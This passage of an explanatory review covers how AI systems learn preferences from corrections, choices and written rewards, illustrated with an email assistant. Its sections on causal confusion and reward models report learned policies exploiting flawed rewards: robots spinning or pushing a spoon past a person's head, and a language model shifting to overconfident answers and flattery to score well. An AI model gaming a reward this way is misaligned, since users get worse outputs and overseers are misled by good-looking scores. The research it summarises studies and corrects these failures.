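Losey and colleagues first compared the rules in simulation. The simulated person wanted the robot to carry a cup closer to the table, but tended to pull it towards their own body as well. With the all-at-once rule, the person had to correct the robot in an average of 5.24 time steps, and spent some of those undoing what it had wrongly learned. With the one-at-a-time rule, the average was 3.56. When the simulated person made perfect corrections, the rules did equally well.

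The researchers also ran two studies with a real robot arm. In one, ten people corrected a robot that learned from their pushes and another that gave way to each push and then returned to its original plan. Each task had only one unknown weight, which made the two learning rules identical, so this study tested whether learning helps at all. People used less force and spent less time pushing the robot that learned. They rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, against 1.7 for the other robot, but they did not find it any more predictable.

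The other study compared the rules directly. Twelve people used both on two tasks in which the robot carried a cup to a table. In one task the cup was too high, and in the other it was also at the wrong angle.

| Measure | Only the height was wrong | Height and angle were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and true weights | No significant difference | One at a time better |
| Final error in cup angle | One at a time better | One at a time better |
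| Final error in height | All at once better | One at a time better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one at a time | Fewer with one at a time |

Oddly, the one-at-a-time rule, which assumes a single intended change, did best when two things needed changing. Losey and colleagues hypothesize that this was because that task was more complex to teach. When only the height needed fixing, the rule protected the angle, which was already right, but made the height harder to teach. Participants thought that the robot understood their corrections better with this rule and that they had less to undo. The rule did not significantly reduce the time or force they used, and they felt no more successful at teaching the robot.

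These conditions favored the one-at-a-time rule more than email would. The researchers showed participants the path to aim for and told them which rule the robot was using. The robot considered only three features, all easy to understand. If it picked the wrong one, participants could correct it by pushing again immediately. Mara makes all her changes and then sends the email, so a wrong pick lasts at least until her next edit.

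Another approach is to stop the features from changing together. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) keep the robot's motion fixed and let a person rearrange the objects around it until the motion is acceptable. Only the object that moved can then explain the edit. In one test, the robot had to learn to avoid a laptop but not the cup beside it. When the robot's motion changed in the examples, every model learned to avoid the area where both objects had been. When the laptop was moved instead, one of the models learned something close to the true preference.

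Ngui and colleagues made the examples themselves and have not yet tested the method with users. A writing assistant could use the same idea by offering a control that shortens a draft without changing its layout. If Mara used this control, the assistant would have no reason to credit bullets.

### Corrections that make sense only together

The rules so far treat each correction as a separate piece of evidence. That can mislead when a person can't fix everything at once. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table. A person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing one arm the right way squeezes or stretches the bag, and the person then moves the other arm to restore the bag's shape. A robot that considers only the first push will conclude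 that the person doesn't mind crushed groceries.

Their method scores the whole sequence of corrections. For each candidate set of weights, the robot adds up the reward of the path after every correction, counting recent paths more heavily, and subtracts the person's total effort. It then compares this score with the best possible score under those weights with the same number of corrections. A candidate is plausible if the two scores are close. Corrections that would have been pointless under a candidate make it less plausible.

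Nine people tried this with two real robot arms, and each corrected five runs. The robot had to infer which of three sets of weights they had been told to teach.

| How the robot interpreted the corrections | Correct inferences |
|---|---|
| As one sequence | 82% |
| By comparing only the first and last paths | 53% |
| One by one | 31% |

A robot that took the corrections one by one did about as well as guessing, which would be right a third of the time. The group was small, and picking from three candidates is much easier than finding weights from scratch. In an online simulation with 15 people, comparing only the first and last paths worked about as well as using the whole sequence of corrections when there was one robot to correct, but much worse when there were two. The order of corrections seems to matter most when fixing one thing temporarily makes another worse.

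An edit record usually contains only the draft and the final version, but an email app could also save the steps in between. Suppose Mara first adds the bullets, which raises brevity by 0.2. She then cuts text, which raises brevity by another 0.3 and removes the warmth. If the assistant applies the all-at-once rule to each step, it ends up with the same weights as before, because the changes add up to the same totals. But if she had wanted only bullets, she could have stopped after the first step. Her later cuts are evidence that she also wanted something else, and that evidence is missing from the final version alone.

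### Turning weights into words

The methods from robotics start with a short, hand-picked list of features, but language models usually work with a much longer list that nobody chose. Wojtowicz and colleagues, for example, use a language model to convert each option's description into 4,096 numbers, few of which would mean anything to a user.

The standard way to learn from choices between two options is the Bradley–Terry model:

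P(person chooses A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−total)), where total = the sum over all features of weight × (feature of A − feature of B)

Fitting this model divides credit much as the all-at-once rule does. Each choice moves every weight in proportion to the difference between the options on that feature. The only change is that the whole update shrinks when the model had already given the choice a high probability. Nothing in the formula makes some differences more plausible causes than others, and twenty choices can't determine 4,096 weights.

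Language models do have some sense of which causes are believable. When someone asks one to explain a choice in words, it tends to give sensible reasons and leave out alphabetical order. Wojtowicz and colleagues use those reasons to build a short list of named dimensions in five steps:

1. They draw 100 pairs of options, from very similar to very different.
2. A language model gives five reasons why someone might choose each option in a pair. The reasons have to be general tastes, such as a liking for slow-building tension, and can't mention the particular options.
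3. The model merges the reasons into about 50 themes, then condenses those into 10 or 15 dimensions, each with a name and a description of its low and high ends.
4. For each dimension, the model judges many pairs of options on which has more of that quality. It judges every pair twice with the order swapped, and the researchers keep only the consistent verdicts. These give each option a score.
5. A regression finds the combination of the 4,096 numbers that best reproduces the scores.

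The dimensions include emotional depth, action and humor for movies, and privacy, efficiency and adherence to tradition for moral dilemmas. The researchers can then describe the difference between two movies with ten numbers instead of 4,096. They can fit a person's weights on those ten alone, so a difference that no dimension captures can't receive any credit.

Because the dimensions have names, users can also check what the model infers. After each choice, the program shows the three dimensions on which the options differed most, relative to the usual range, each with a statement such as "You value Tradition Adherence". This resembles the shortcut for picking a feature on the robot arm, but the program asks the person before relying on the result. In one version of the interface, people affirm or remove each statement. In the other, they can move it along a five-level scale, which for movies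 runs from "prefer to skip" to "love". The program averages the answers for each dimension, counting a removed statement as zero, and then looks for weights that fit the choices and stay close to those averages.

Mara could use an interface like this to correct the credit that remained after three edits. If the assistant told her that she likes bullet points, she could remove the statement, which would move the weight on bullets back towards zero. But she could correct only the three statements the assistant showed her, and these would probably not include a cause that changed very little in the edit.

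### Two experiments with choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method in two preregistered experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. In one, 450 people chose the more ethical or understandable of two actions in everyday moral dilemmas. In the other, 449 people chose which of two movies they would rather watch. Everyone made 20 choices, and the model had to predict each choice from the others.

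The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. One group only made choices, and for this group they compared the named dimensions with a random projection, which reduces the 4,096 numbers to ten random combinations. The other two groups also gave feedback, each using a different version of the interface, and for these groups they compared the named dimensions with and without the feedback.

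| What was added | Moral dilemmas | Movies |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Affirming or removing statements | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Choosing a level on the scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

All the gains were statistically significant, but the small loss was not. Feedback helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, so it may be most valuable for a new user. As the number of choices grew, the models with and without feedback converged.

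A random projection is a weak baseline, so the researchers also tried principal components, a standard technique that finds the ten combinations on which the options vary most, without using any names or reasons. The named dimensions predicted better than these for moral dilemmas but only about as well for movies. So some of the 6.8-point gain for movies probably comes from having any good short list of dimensions, rather than from a language model selecting ones that people care about. Named dimensions still have the advantage that a user can read and correct them, unlike principal components.

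The people who affirmed or removed statements about movies saw two summaries of their tastes, one based only on their choices and one that also used their feedback. They clearly preferred the second summary and rated the predictions that came with it as more accurate, but the feedback had not improved prediction. The second summary may have felt right because it repeated what they had just told the program.

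The researchers produced the summaries with settings they had fixed in advance, but the gains in the table come from settings they tuned afterwards on other participants. With the fixed settings, feedback improved prediction significantly in only one of the four cases, that of people who affirmed or removed statements about dilemmas, where the gain was 1.8 points. People still preferred the summary with feedback in all four cases. So if an assistant asks Mara whether its description of her sounds right, she could say yes even though it hasn't learned to write a better draft.

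Named dimensions may also do a poor job of separating the causes of an edit. Wojtowicz and colleagues built a set of 15 dimensions for responses written by language models, the closest of their subjects to Mara's emails, but did not test it with people. The set includes conciseness, structure, clarity and efficiency. The researchers measured how independent each dimension was of the rest, from 0 (redundant) to 1 (unrelated). The average was 0.54, compared with 0.84 for movies and 0.88 for moral dilemmas, and conciseness scored 0.47. The dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between responses. If concise responses also tend to be efficient and clear, naming these qualities separately does not show which one the user wanted.

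### What a user's confirmation is worth

Confirmation still helps, but how much depends on when the assistant asks and what it asks about. Lai and colleagues found that urgency did not predict when people wanted help with an email. Participants in their study explained each choice as they made it, then looked back on all of them in a survey. They mentioned urgency in 20% of the explanations given at the time and in 66% of the later reflections. Part of that gap arises because each reflection covered more themes. Even so, it suggests asking Mara about an edit soon after she makes it, before she replaces the details with a neat theory. Prompt answers can still name the wrong cause, since urgency was also the most common reason participants gave at the time.

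The wording of the question also matters. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed how 1,396 people rated more than 29,000 responses from 21 language models. Before rating, participants said how much they cared about broad qualities such as factuality and creativity. These priorities did not predict how much weight a person's ratings gave to length, but specific requests did. Length counted for less among people who had requested shorter answers, including in previous conversations, and for more among people who had requested longer ones.

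People's stated reasons for a choice also reflected their impressions of the response more than its measurable features. Someone who says they chose a response because it was helpful may be describing their impression accurately without knowing what in the text produced it. So the assistant learns little about whether to use bullets if Mara agrees that she likes "clear communication", but it has better reason to shift credit to brevity if she agrees that the email was too long.

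Chen and colleagues also found that people differed consistently in how much they cared about length. But with about six conversations per person, they could not estimate any one person's weights well. Using personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people in general prefer improved them by 1.11 points. Mara's assistant has even less data, only three edits, so what most people want from a work email may be a better guide to her next draft than weights of 0.6, 0.4 and −0.2.

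## Recognising when the edits cannot settle the cause

When an assistant is unsure why Mara edits, waiting for more edits helps only if the new edits are more likely under one explanation than under another.

Suppose the assistant is considering two explanations for Mara's cuts. Either she wants all her text short, or she wants only text for her manager short. Each explanation starts with a probability of 0.5, and under either one, there is a 0.8 probability that she will cut a long email to her manager. After five such cuts, or fifty, the assistant has multiplied both probabilities by 0.8 the same number of times, so they are still equal and rescale to 0.5 each.

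Then Mara leaves a long email to a friend as it is. She would do this with probability 0.2 if she wants all her text to be short, and 0.9 if she wants only text for her manager to be short. Multiplying each by 0.5 gives 0.10 and 0.45, which become 0.18 and 0.82 when rescaled to sum to 1.

| Evidence so far | All text short | Only text for her manager short |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Five cuts to emails for her manager | 0.50 | 0.50 |
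| One long email to a friend, left alone | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| A second long email to a friend, left alone | 0.05 | 0.95 |

If Mara had instead cut the first email to her friend, the probabilities would have moved to 0.89 and 0.11. Either way, we learn more about the cause of her edits from one email to a new reader than from any number of emails to the same reader.

These results depend on the 0.2 and the 0.9, which come from the assistant's observation model. Suppose Mara is too busy to edit anything half the time. The chance that she leaves the first email to her friend unedited rises from 0.2 to 0.6 under one explanation and from 0.9 to 0.95 under the other, and the posterior moves only to 0.39 and 0.61. It would therefore help the assistant to learn from Mara's behaviour both how she edits and what she wants, but there is a limit to how far it can do both.

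### Why behaviour cannot separate wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split any explanation of behaviour into two parts. One is a reward function, R, for what the person wants. The other is a planner, p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's habits, biases and mistakes. If π stands for what the person does in every possible situation, an explanation fits when

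p(R) = π

They assume that the observer already knows π completely. In Mara's case, the assistant would know how she would edit any draft to any reader, so it would learn nothing new from seeing more emails.

1. Every reward function fits. For any R, there is a planner that ignores R and produces π regardless. Even complete knowledge of Mara's edits therefore rules out no preference at all.
2. A wrong guess can be very costly. Whatever the observer does on the person's behalf, there is some reward function under which the loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.
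3. The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits already contains a recipe for π, because applying p to R gives π. So no explanation can be much simpler than π itself.
4. Some absurd explanations are about that simple. They consist of π and a few short instructions.
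5. Every sensible explanation has an opposite that is about equally simple. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged, because the two reversals cancel out.
6. The sensible explanation is probably more complex than the absurd ones. It has to specify a person's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

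The first three explanations in this table are the absurd ones from step 4. The last two are a sensible explanation and its opposite.

| What Mara wants | How she edits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | She makes these edits anyway |
| To make exactly these edits | Perfectly |
| To avoid making exactly these edits | She always does the worst thing possible |
| Short emails | Mostly well, with lapses when she is tired |
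| Long emails | Mostly backwards, with lapses when she is tired |

Armstrong and Mindermann offer step 6 as a conjecture because they cannot formally define a sensible explanation. If the conjecture is true, a preference for simplicity will favour absurd explanations. Even if it is false, the sensible explanation at best ties with its opposite on simplicity.

The measure of complexity is a possible weak point, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation takes a single character. The proof covers only languages in which a short program can perform operations such as reversing a reward function, but ordinary languages meet this condition. The result still holds if complexity includes a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex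 would exclude the three absurd explanations, but other absurd ones could divide the complexity more evenly.

### What knowledge of people adds

People seem to manage this task every day. A colleague who saw Mara's edit would not wonder whether she loves long emails and edits against her own preference. Armstrong and Mindermann raise this point, and add that people often agree about what someone else wants and where that person is going wrong. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, they conclude that people must share assumptions that come from neither observation nor a preference for simpler explanations. They call these normative assumptions. An assistant could start from the same ones, for instance that people usually edit towards what they like.

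The formula for reward-rational choice already contains this assumption, because it gives better edits a higher probability than worse ones. That rules out the possibility that Mara edits backwards. But the formula treats mistakes as random, and many human mistakes are systematic. If someone makes the same mistake every time, an assistant using the formula will conclude that they wanted the result.

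Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to illustrate what other evidence could help. Alice has very strong cards, but Bob is playing as if he has the one hand that beats hers. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be relying on his confident manner. These goals are exact opposites in this hand, yet both explain the call. If we could see whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob, we could tell which goal she had. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would also help, although Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting other people's behaviour already involves a huge number of assumptions.

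So the reply works against the absurd explanations, which would do the most damage, but it does much less to separate the ordinary ones. Liking brevity, being in a hurry and writing to a manager who skims are all normal reasons to cut an email, and general knowledge of psychology can give only rough odds on each. People also don't fully share their assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and an experiment in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

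Knowledge of people thus returns the assistant to the situation in the first calculation, where a few plausible explanations remain and an email to a different reader can help decide between them.

### Good predictions, bad behaviour

A standard way to check a learned preference is to hold back some of the data and see whether the model predicts it. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) systematically studied how a model can pass this check and still be wrong. They used simulated robots with known true reward functions. To get attempts of varying quality, they added different amounts of random movement to an expert's behaviour. They used the true reward to label the better attempt in each pair, and trained a neural network to learn a reward function from 52,326 of these comparisons. They then trained one robot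 to maximize the learned reward and another to maximize the true one.

| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the tip of an arm to a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the first task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Fast movement was correlated with slightly better attempts in the training data, so the learned reward gave some credit for speed. The trained robot spun much faster than in any of those attempts, and the small error grew with its speed. The learned reward gave the spinning robot 45.0 points and the robot that usually reached the target 3.4.

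In the feeding task, nearly all the attempts had approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction instead of getting it closer to the mouth. Moving the spoon forward also brings it closer to the mouth until it reaches the face, but the robot kept going until the spoon was behind the person's head.

Part of the problem was distractor features, which are inputs that had no effect on the true reward. The arm task had eight distractors, including joint angles and speeds, and five features that mattered. Feeding had 21 distractors and 19 features that mattered, and scratching had 23 and 19. Removing the distractors greatly improved performance on the arm task but didn't help with feeding, where the network had misused a feature that did matter. Performance on scratching improved sharply when the researchers added a feature that directly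 recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch.

Missing features did as much harm as extra ones. In another test of feeding, the success rate was 97% when the network's input included everything relevant to the true reward, and 4% when it left out what happened to the food. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. An assistant that doesn't know Mara's manager skims is in a similar position, because the real cause of her edits is missing from its data.

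More data of the same kind helped some tasks much more than others. Going from 780 comparisons to 52,326 raised success at feeding from 6% to 60%, but only from 4% to 10% on the arm task and from 0% to 1% at scratching. In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues also spent 50 rounds adding comparisons that involved the robot's latest behaviour, and performance stayed poor. But for a simulated runner whose true reward depended almost entirely on its speed, the two larger datasets produced a roughly correct learned reward.

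These robots were trained to maximise the learned reward, which took them far from anything in the data. An assistant that only made small changes to its usual drafts would run less risk. But an assistant that wrongly credited bullets could predict Mara's edits to her manager's emails very well and still turn a condolence note into a list when it tried to please her.

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid-world tasks to test for this problem, which they call reward confusion. In three of them, an agent walks to a goal carrying a glass of water. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. If every good example ends with the agent stopping at the goal, still water predicts success just as well as reaching the goal does, and a learner may reward standing still anywhere. In the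 other three tasks, a misleading pattern holds in 90% of the training cases but not in the test. For example, the key the agent must fetch is usually yellow in training.

In one of the water tasks, obstacles appear at random and block the agent's way. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti included this task because the obstacles make the agent stop in random places, which gives the learner a chance to find out that still water isn't the goal. The obstacles play the same role as Mara's email to her friend.

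They also proposed a method that chooses the most informative examples and ranks them all, instead of comparing isolated pairs. On a task with lava to avoid, it averaged 17.7 points, compared with 8.7 for standard preference learning with the same number of comparisons. The main difference was that fewer runs learned the misleading goal. But each task had only five runs, the researchers describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong, and every method did badly on one task.

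### Length and style in reward models

The same problem affects language models. Developers often train them with a reward model, which learns to score responses from people's comparisons of them. Longer answers are often more complete, so a reward model can learn to score length itself highly.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where extra words don't change whether an answer is right. Each problem had an incorrect answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a version of the correct answer padded to about 477 words. A model that ignored length would choose the correct answer over the incorrect one just as often when the correct answer was padded.

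None of the five did. An older model did no better than chance when the answers were of normal length, but usually chose the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also reports that standard reward models for mathematics have a marked bias against longer answers.

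The models also gave undue weight to features other than length. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when a correct answer began with an expression of doubt, and their scores depended on how closely a response resembled the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length and doubt by finding the direction in a reward model's internal activity that separated, for example, long answers from short ones, and removing it. The bias about style and the models' tendency to favour responses that agree with the user were harder to reduce this way.

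These tests work because they vary one feature and hold the rest fixed, which Mara's edits rarely do. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) similarly compared rewritten responses with the same content but different lengths. Another option is to plant a false cause. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) made the phrase "Yes, you are right." correlate with correct answers in the training data, so the researchers knew in advance which feature deserved no credit. Their causal reward models, designed to ignore such links, led to fewer flattering responses. A developer could test a writing assistant this way with a simulated user who wants only brevity but whose edits always add bullets.

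Even when researchers find a false cause, removing it may not solve the problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for long responses. The responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. Training had shifted from exploiting the reward model's bias towards long responses to exploiting its bias towards confident ones.

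Lamparth and colleagues then proved that scores on a fixed set of test responses cannot reveal this kind of shift. A correction that works, one that moves the bias to another feature and one that overcorrects can all produce identical scores, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every response in the set. The differences appear in the responses the model writes after training, so evaluators have to examine those and measure features besides the one they corrected. None of the 30 published corrections that the researchers surveyed came with the evidence needed to show that it had worked.

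Mara's assistant could have the same problem. If its developers noticed that it gave too much credit to length and corrected this, it could then wrongly credit bullets or a cold tone for her cuts. It would still predict her past edits well, so someone would have to look at its new drafts to find the mistake.

### When nothing on the list fits

So far, the right explanation has been one of those under consideration. If it is missing from the list, keeping track of uncertainty doesn't help, because the posterior probabilities of the listed explanations always add up to 1.

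Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, proposed a way for robots to notice this. It uses β, the number that sets how reliably a person chooses the better option. Most methods fix β in advance. Theirs treats it as unknown and infers it along with the weights:

P(weights, β | correction) ∝ P(correction | weights, β) × P(weights, β)

The symbol ∝ means that the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1. High values of β gain probability if some set of weights makes the correction look like a good choice, and low values gain if it looks like a poor choice under every set. At β = 0 every correction is equally likely whatever the person wants, so the robot learns nothing about the weights. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, the 2020 extension of this work, calls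 the inferred β the robot's situational confidence.

The effect appears in the earlier example, where Mara likes either brevity or bullets and chooses among four versions of an email. The assistant again gives the two preferences even odds, and now it separately gives even odds to β being 2 or 0.

| What Mara sends | Probability that β is 0 | Probability that she likes brevity | The same, with β fixed at 2 |
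|---|---|---|---|
| Short, in paragraphs | 50% | 69% | 88% |
| Short, in bullets | 36% | 50% | 50% |
| Long, in paragraphs | 81% | 50% | 50% |

In the first row, the assistant learns less than it would with β fixed, because it allows that the email may have been short for some other reason. In the last row, neither preference explains the version Mara sent, and the assistant assigns an 81% probability to its list being no use here. A second email like that would raise the probability to 95%.

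The middle row shows that an assistant can be confident in the list without knowing the cause. Either preference would lead to a short bulleted email, so β probably isn't 0, but the assistant still can't tell which preference is right. An email to a friend might settle that question, whereas an assistant in the last row's situation needs a new explanation.

### Detecting a poor fit from wasted effort

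Considering every combination of weights and β takes too long while someone is pushing a robot arm. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β from how much effort the person seems to have wasted. The robot measures how the push changed the features it knows about, then works out the gentlest push that would have changed them by the same amount. The estimate is

β = k ÷ (2 × (effort of the actual push − effort of the gentlest push))

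Effort is the square of the force, and k is the number of separate directions in which the robot measures force. Suppose the robot's model includes only the cup's height above the table. If a person pushes the cup straight down, little effort is wasted and β is high. If they push it mostly sideways and it happens to drop a little, a much gentler push would have lowered it as far. β is then low, and the person probably wanted something other than a lower cup.

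Twelve people each pushed the arm to correct one feature, such as the angle of the cup, while the robot followed a fixed path. The researchers then calculated β twice, first as if the robot knew about that feature and then as if it didn't. β was significantly higher under the first assumption (p = 0.0017). From these pushes they learned how to convert β into the probability that the robot's list explains a correction. That probability is adjusted for how well the changed features fit the robot's current weights, which gives a number s between 0 and 1. The robot multiplies each all-at-once update by s, so it follows the ordinary rule when s is 1 and keeps its old weights when s is 0.

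In the main study, twelve people used both rules on four tasks. The robot carried a cup too high in two of them and at the wrong angle in the other two. The robot's list included the feature that needed correcting in only one task of each kind.

| Measure | Feature on the list | Feature missing from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the robot's path and the right one | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Smaller with the scaled rule (p = 0.001) |
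| Total movement of the weights during learning | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Less with the scaled rule (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the scaled rule (p = 0.0046). They reported no significant difference in how well the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted. That is unsurprising, since a robot that ignores a correction it can't explain avoids learning the wrong thing without learning what the person wanted. The study was small, and the researchers had shown participants the path to aim for.

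A writing assistant could also check whether an edit took more work than the suspected preference required. If Mara shortens an email by deleting two paragraphs, a preference for brevity explains her edit well. If she instead retypes the whole email to reach the same length, she has done far more work than brevity required and probably wanted something else, such as a different tone. This would be a rough guide at best, since some people retype out of habit.

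### What a long list can hide

The 2020 work also tested demonstrations. Twelve people guided the arm across a table while keeping the cup away from their own bodies. The robot's list included distance from a laptop but not distance from the person. From one starting position, no set of weights explained what people did, and the robot's confidence was appropriately low. From another, some of the paths that avoided the person also happened to avoid the laptop. Given one of these paths, the robot wrongly inferred, with high confidence, that the person was trying to keep the cup away from the laptop.

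The method can't catch a wrong-feature error when a feature on its list changes along with the real cause. Suppose Mara's firm forbids client details in email and her assistant doesn't know about the rule. When she deletes the details, the email gets shorter, so brevity appears to explain the edit fully. In the robot study, the robot became less confident when it considered all twelve paths together, because some avoided only the person. Mara's assistant would similarly need to see her leave a long email without client details unedited before it could doubt that brevity was the cause.

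Bobu and colleagues describe the more general form of this problem as perhaps the biggest limitation of their work. The more explanations a list contains, the more likely one of them is to fit a given correction, even if the real cause is missing. Their robots considered only a few features, whereas a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any edit. An assistant that used one to explain Mara's edits might therefore never find an edit it couldn't explain. The only remedy Bobu and colleagues see is a larger and more varied set of examples, since a wrong explanation that fits one example is less likely to fit them all.

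A low β is also ambiguous, because their method can't tell whether the list is missing a feature or the observation model is wrong. If Mara edits an email carelessly, or in some systematic way that the formula doesn't allow for, her edit may look just like one made for a reason the assistant has never considered. Learning little from the edit is sensible in either case. But adding features would help only if the list was missing something, and if Mara was just being careless, the extra features would give the assistant more ways to explain her mistakes as preferences.

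## Inverse reward design: reading an instruction in the setting it was written for

Mara's assistant will eventually save one of its guesses as a rule, such as "use short bullet points". The rule may fit every email it came from and still be wrong for an email to a client or a grieving colleague. Engineers who write reward functions for robots face the same problem, because they check a reward in the situations they can think of and the robot then encounters others. Inverse reward design, a method introduced by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2017, treats a written reward as strong evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind, and as weak evidence elsewhere.

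### What the designer wrote and what she wanted

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to cross grass and dirt, so she writes a reward for getting there quickly and staying off the grass where possible. Later the robot comes to some lava. Alice never thought of lava and her reward doesn't penalise it, so a robot that takes the reward literally drives straight into it.

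The reward Alice wrote is the proxy reward. The true reward captures what she wants, including a penalty for lava, though she has never put it into numbers. The training environment is the world she wrote the proxy for, including its terrain and the moves the robot can make. The robot is given the proxy and the training environment, and has to infer the true reward.

The training environment had no lava, so a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The missing penalty therefore doesn't show that Alice is indifferent to lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this reasoning to the way people interpret speech. If someone tells us that some of the apples are red, we usually conclude that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The robot likewise considers what Alice would have written if she had wanted something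 else, and she could easily have written the same reward if she had wanted it to avoid lava.

### From the proxy to a posterior

The method rests on one assumption: a proxy is likely to the extent that it leads to behaviour of high true value in the training environment. As a formula,

P(proxy | true reward, training environment) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour the proxy produces in training)

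This is the same kind of observation model as the one for corrections, except that Alice chooses among reward functions and β measures how well she designs them.

Suppose the training environment has two routes, a shortcut over grass and a longer dirt path. Alice can write a proxy that penalises grass, which sends the robot along the dirt path, or one that ignores grass, which sends it over the shortcut. Her preferred route is worth 1 to her, the other is worth 0, and β is 2. The table shows how likely she is to write the proxy that penalises grass, and what the robot should conclude if it starts with even odds.

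| Question about Alice | Chance of this proxy if yes | Chance of this proxy if no | Posterior for yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does she want the robot off the grass? | 0.88 | 0.12 | 88% |
| Does she want the robot out of lava? | Same as for no | Same as for yes | 50% |

The proxy is good evidence about grass because the robot's route in training depended on grass, but it provides no evidence about lava at any value of β.

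In general, let w stand for the weights in the true reward and f for the average features of the robot's behaviour in training under Alice's proxy, so that w·f is the average true reward of that behaviour. Then

P(w | proxy, training environment) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·f) ÷ Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of the weights before the robot sees the proxy. Z(w) is the normalising constant, the sum of exp(β × w·f) over every proxy Alice could have written, using each proxy's own f.

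### The constant and two ways round it

Dividing by Z(w) stops the robot from favouring weights that make everything look good. Weights that add five points to every route would make Alice's proxy look excellent, but they would do the same for every other proxy, so the division cancels the bonus.

Z(w) is very hard to compute. Weights can take any value, so Alice could have written infinitely many proxies, and the robot has to solve a planning problem to find f for each one. The robot also can't ignore Z(w), because it is different for each set of weights the robot considers.

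Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One replaces the full sum with a sum over a random sample of proxies. The robot plans once for each proxy in the sample and reuses the results for every candidate w. They found that adding w itself to the sample helped. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests this is because the largest term dominates a sum of exponentials, and no proxy produces behaviour that scores higher under w than the behaviour w itself produces.

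The other approximation sums over all the paths the robot could take in training, instead of over all the proxies. This turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot computes how it would behave in training under the proxy, then treats this behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times. β is larger when Alice is assumed to be better at designing rewards. This method gives the benefit of demonstrations without Alice having to drive the robot herself.

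### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid on which a simulated robot moves in four directions towards a target. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. There were four versions of the task:

| Version | What the robot could sense | Why the proxy could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing lava | A separate feature for each terrain, including lava | Nothing in training depended on the weight for lava |
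| Two sensors | Two readings of the terrain, which always agreed in training | The readings disagreed about lava |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers, with a different spread for each terrain | The proxy came from examples of dirt, grass and target, so its score for lava was arbitrary |
| Classifier | The same numbers, sorted into dirt, grass or target | The classifier had to put lava into one of the three |

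In the version with two sensors, the proxy uses only one of them. A reward that used the other sensor, or a mix of both, would have led to the same behaviour in training, so the robot assigns all of these rewards about the same probability. In the test, lava gives a reading like the target's on the proxy's sensor and like grass on the other. A robot that follows the proxy literally may head for the lava if it is closer than the real target. Under the full posterior, lava scores well on some plausible rewards and badly on others. The real target scores well on all of them because both sensors give the reading expected of a target.

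The researchers compared a literal robot with robots that used inverse reward design and planned cautiously, measuring the share of runs in which each touched lava. The cautious robots touched lava less often than the literal robot, both when the lava feature was untested and when the two sensors disagreed. Results with raw observations were much the same, even though the robot had no feature for lava. The researchers showed these results in a bar chart and gave no exact figures in the text.

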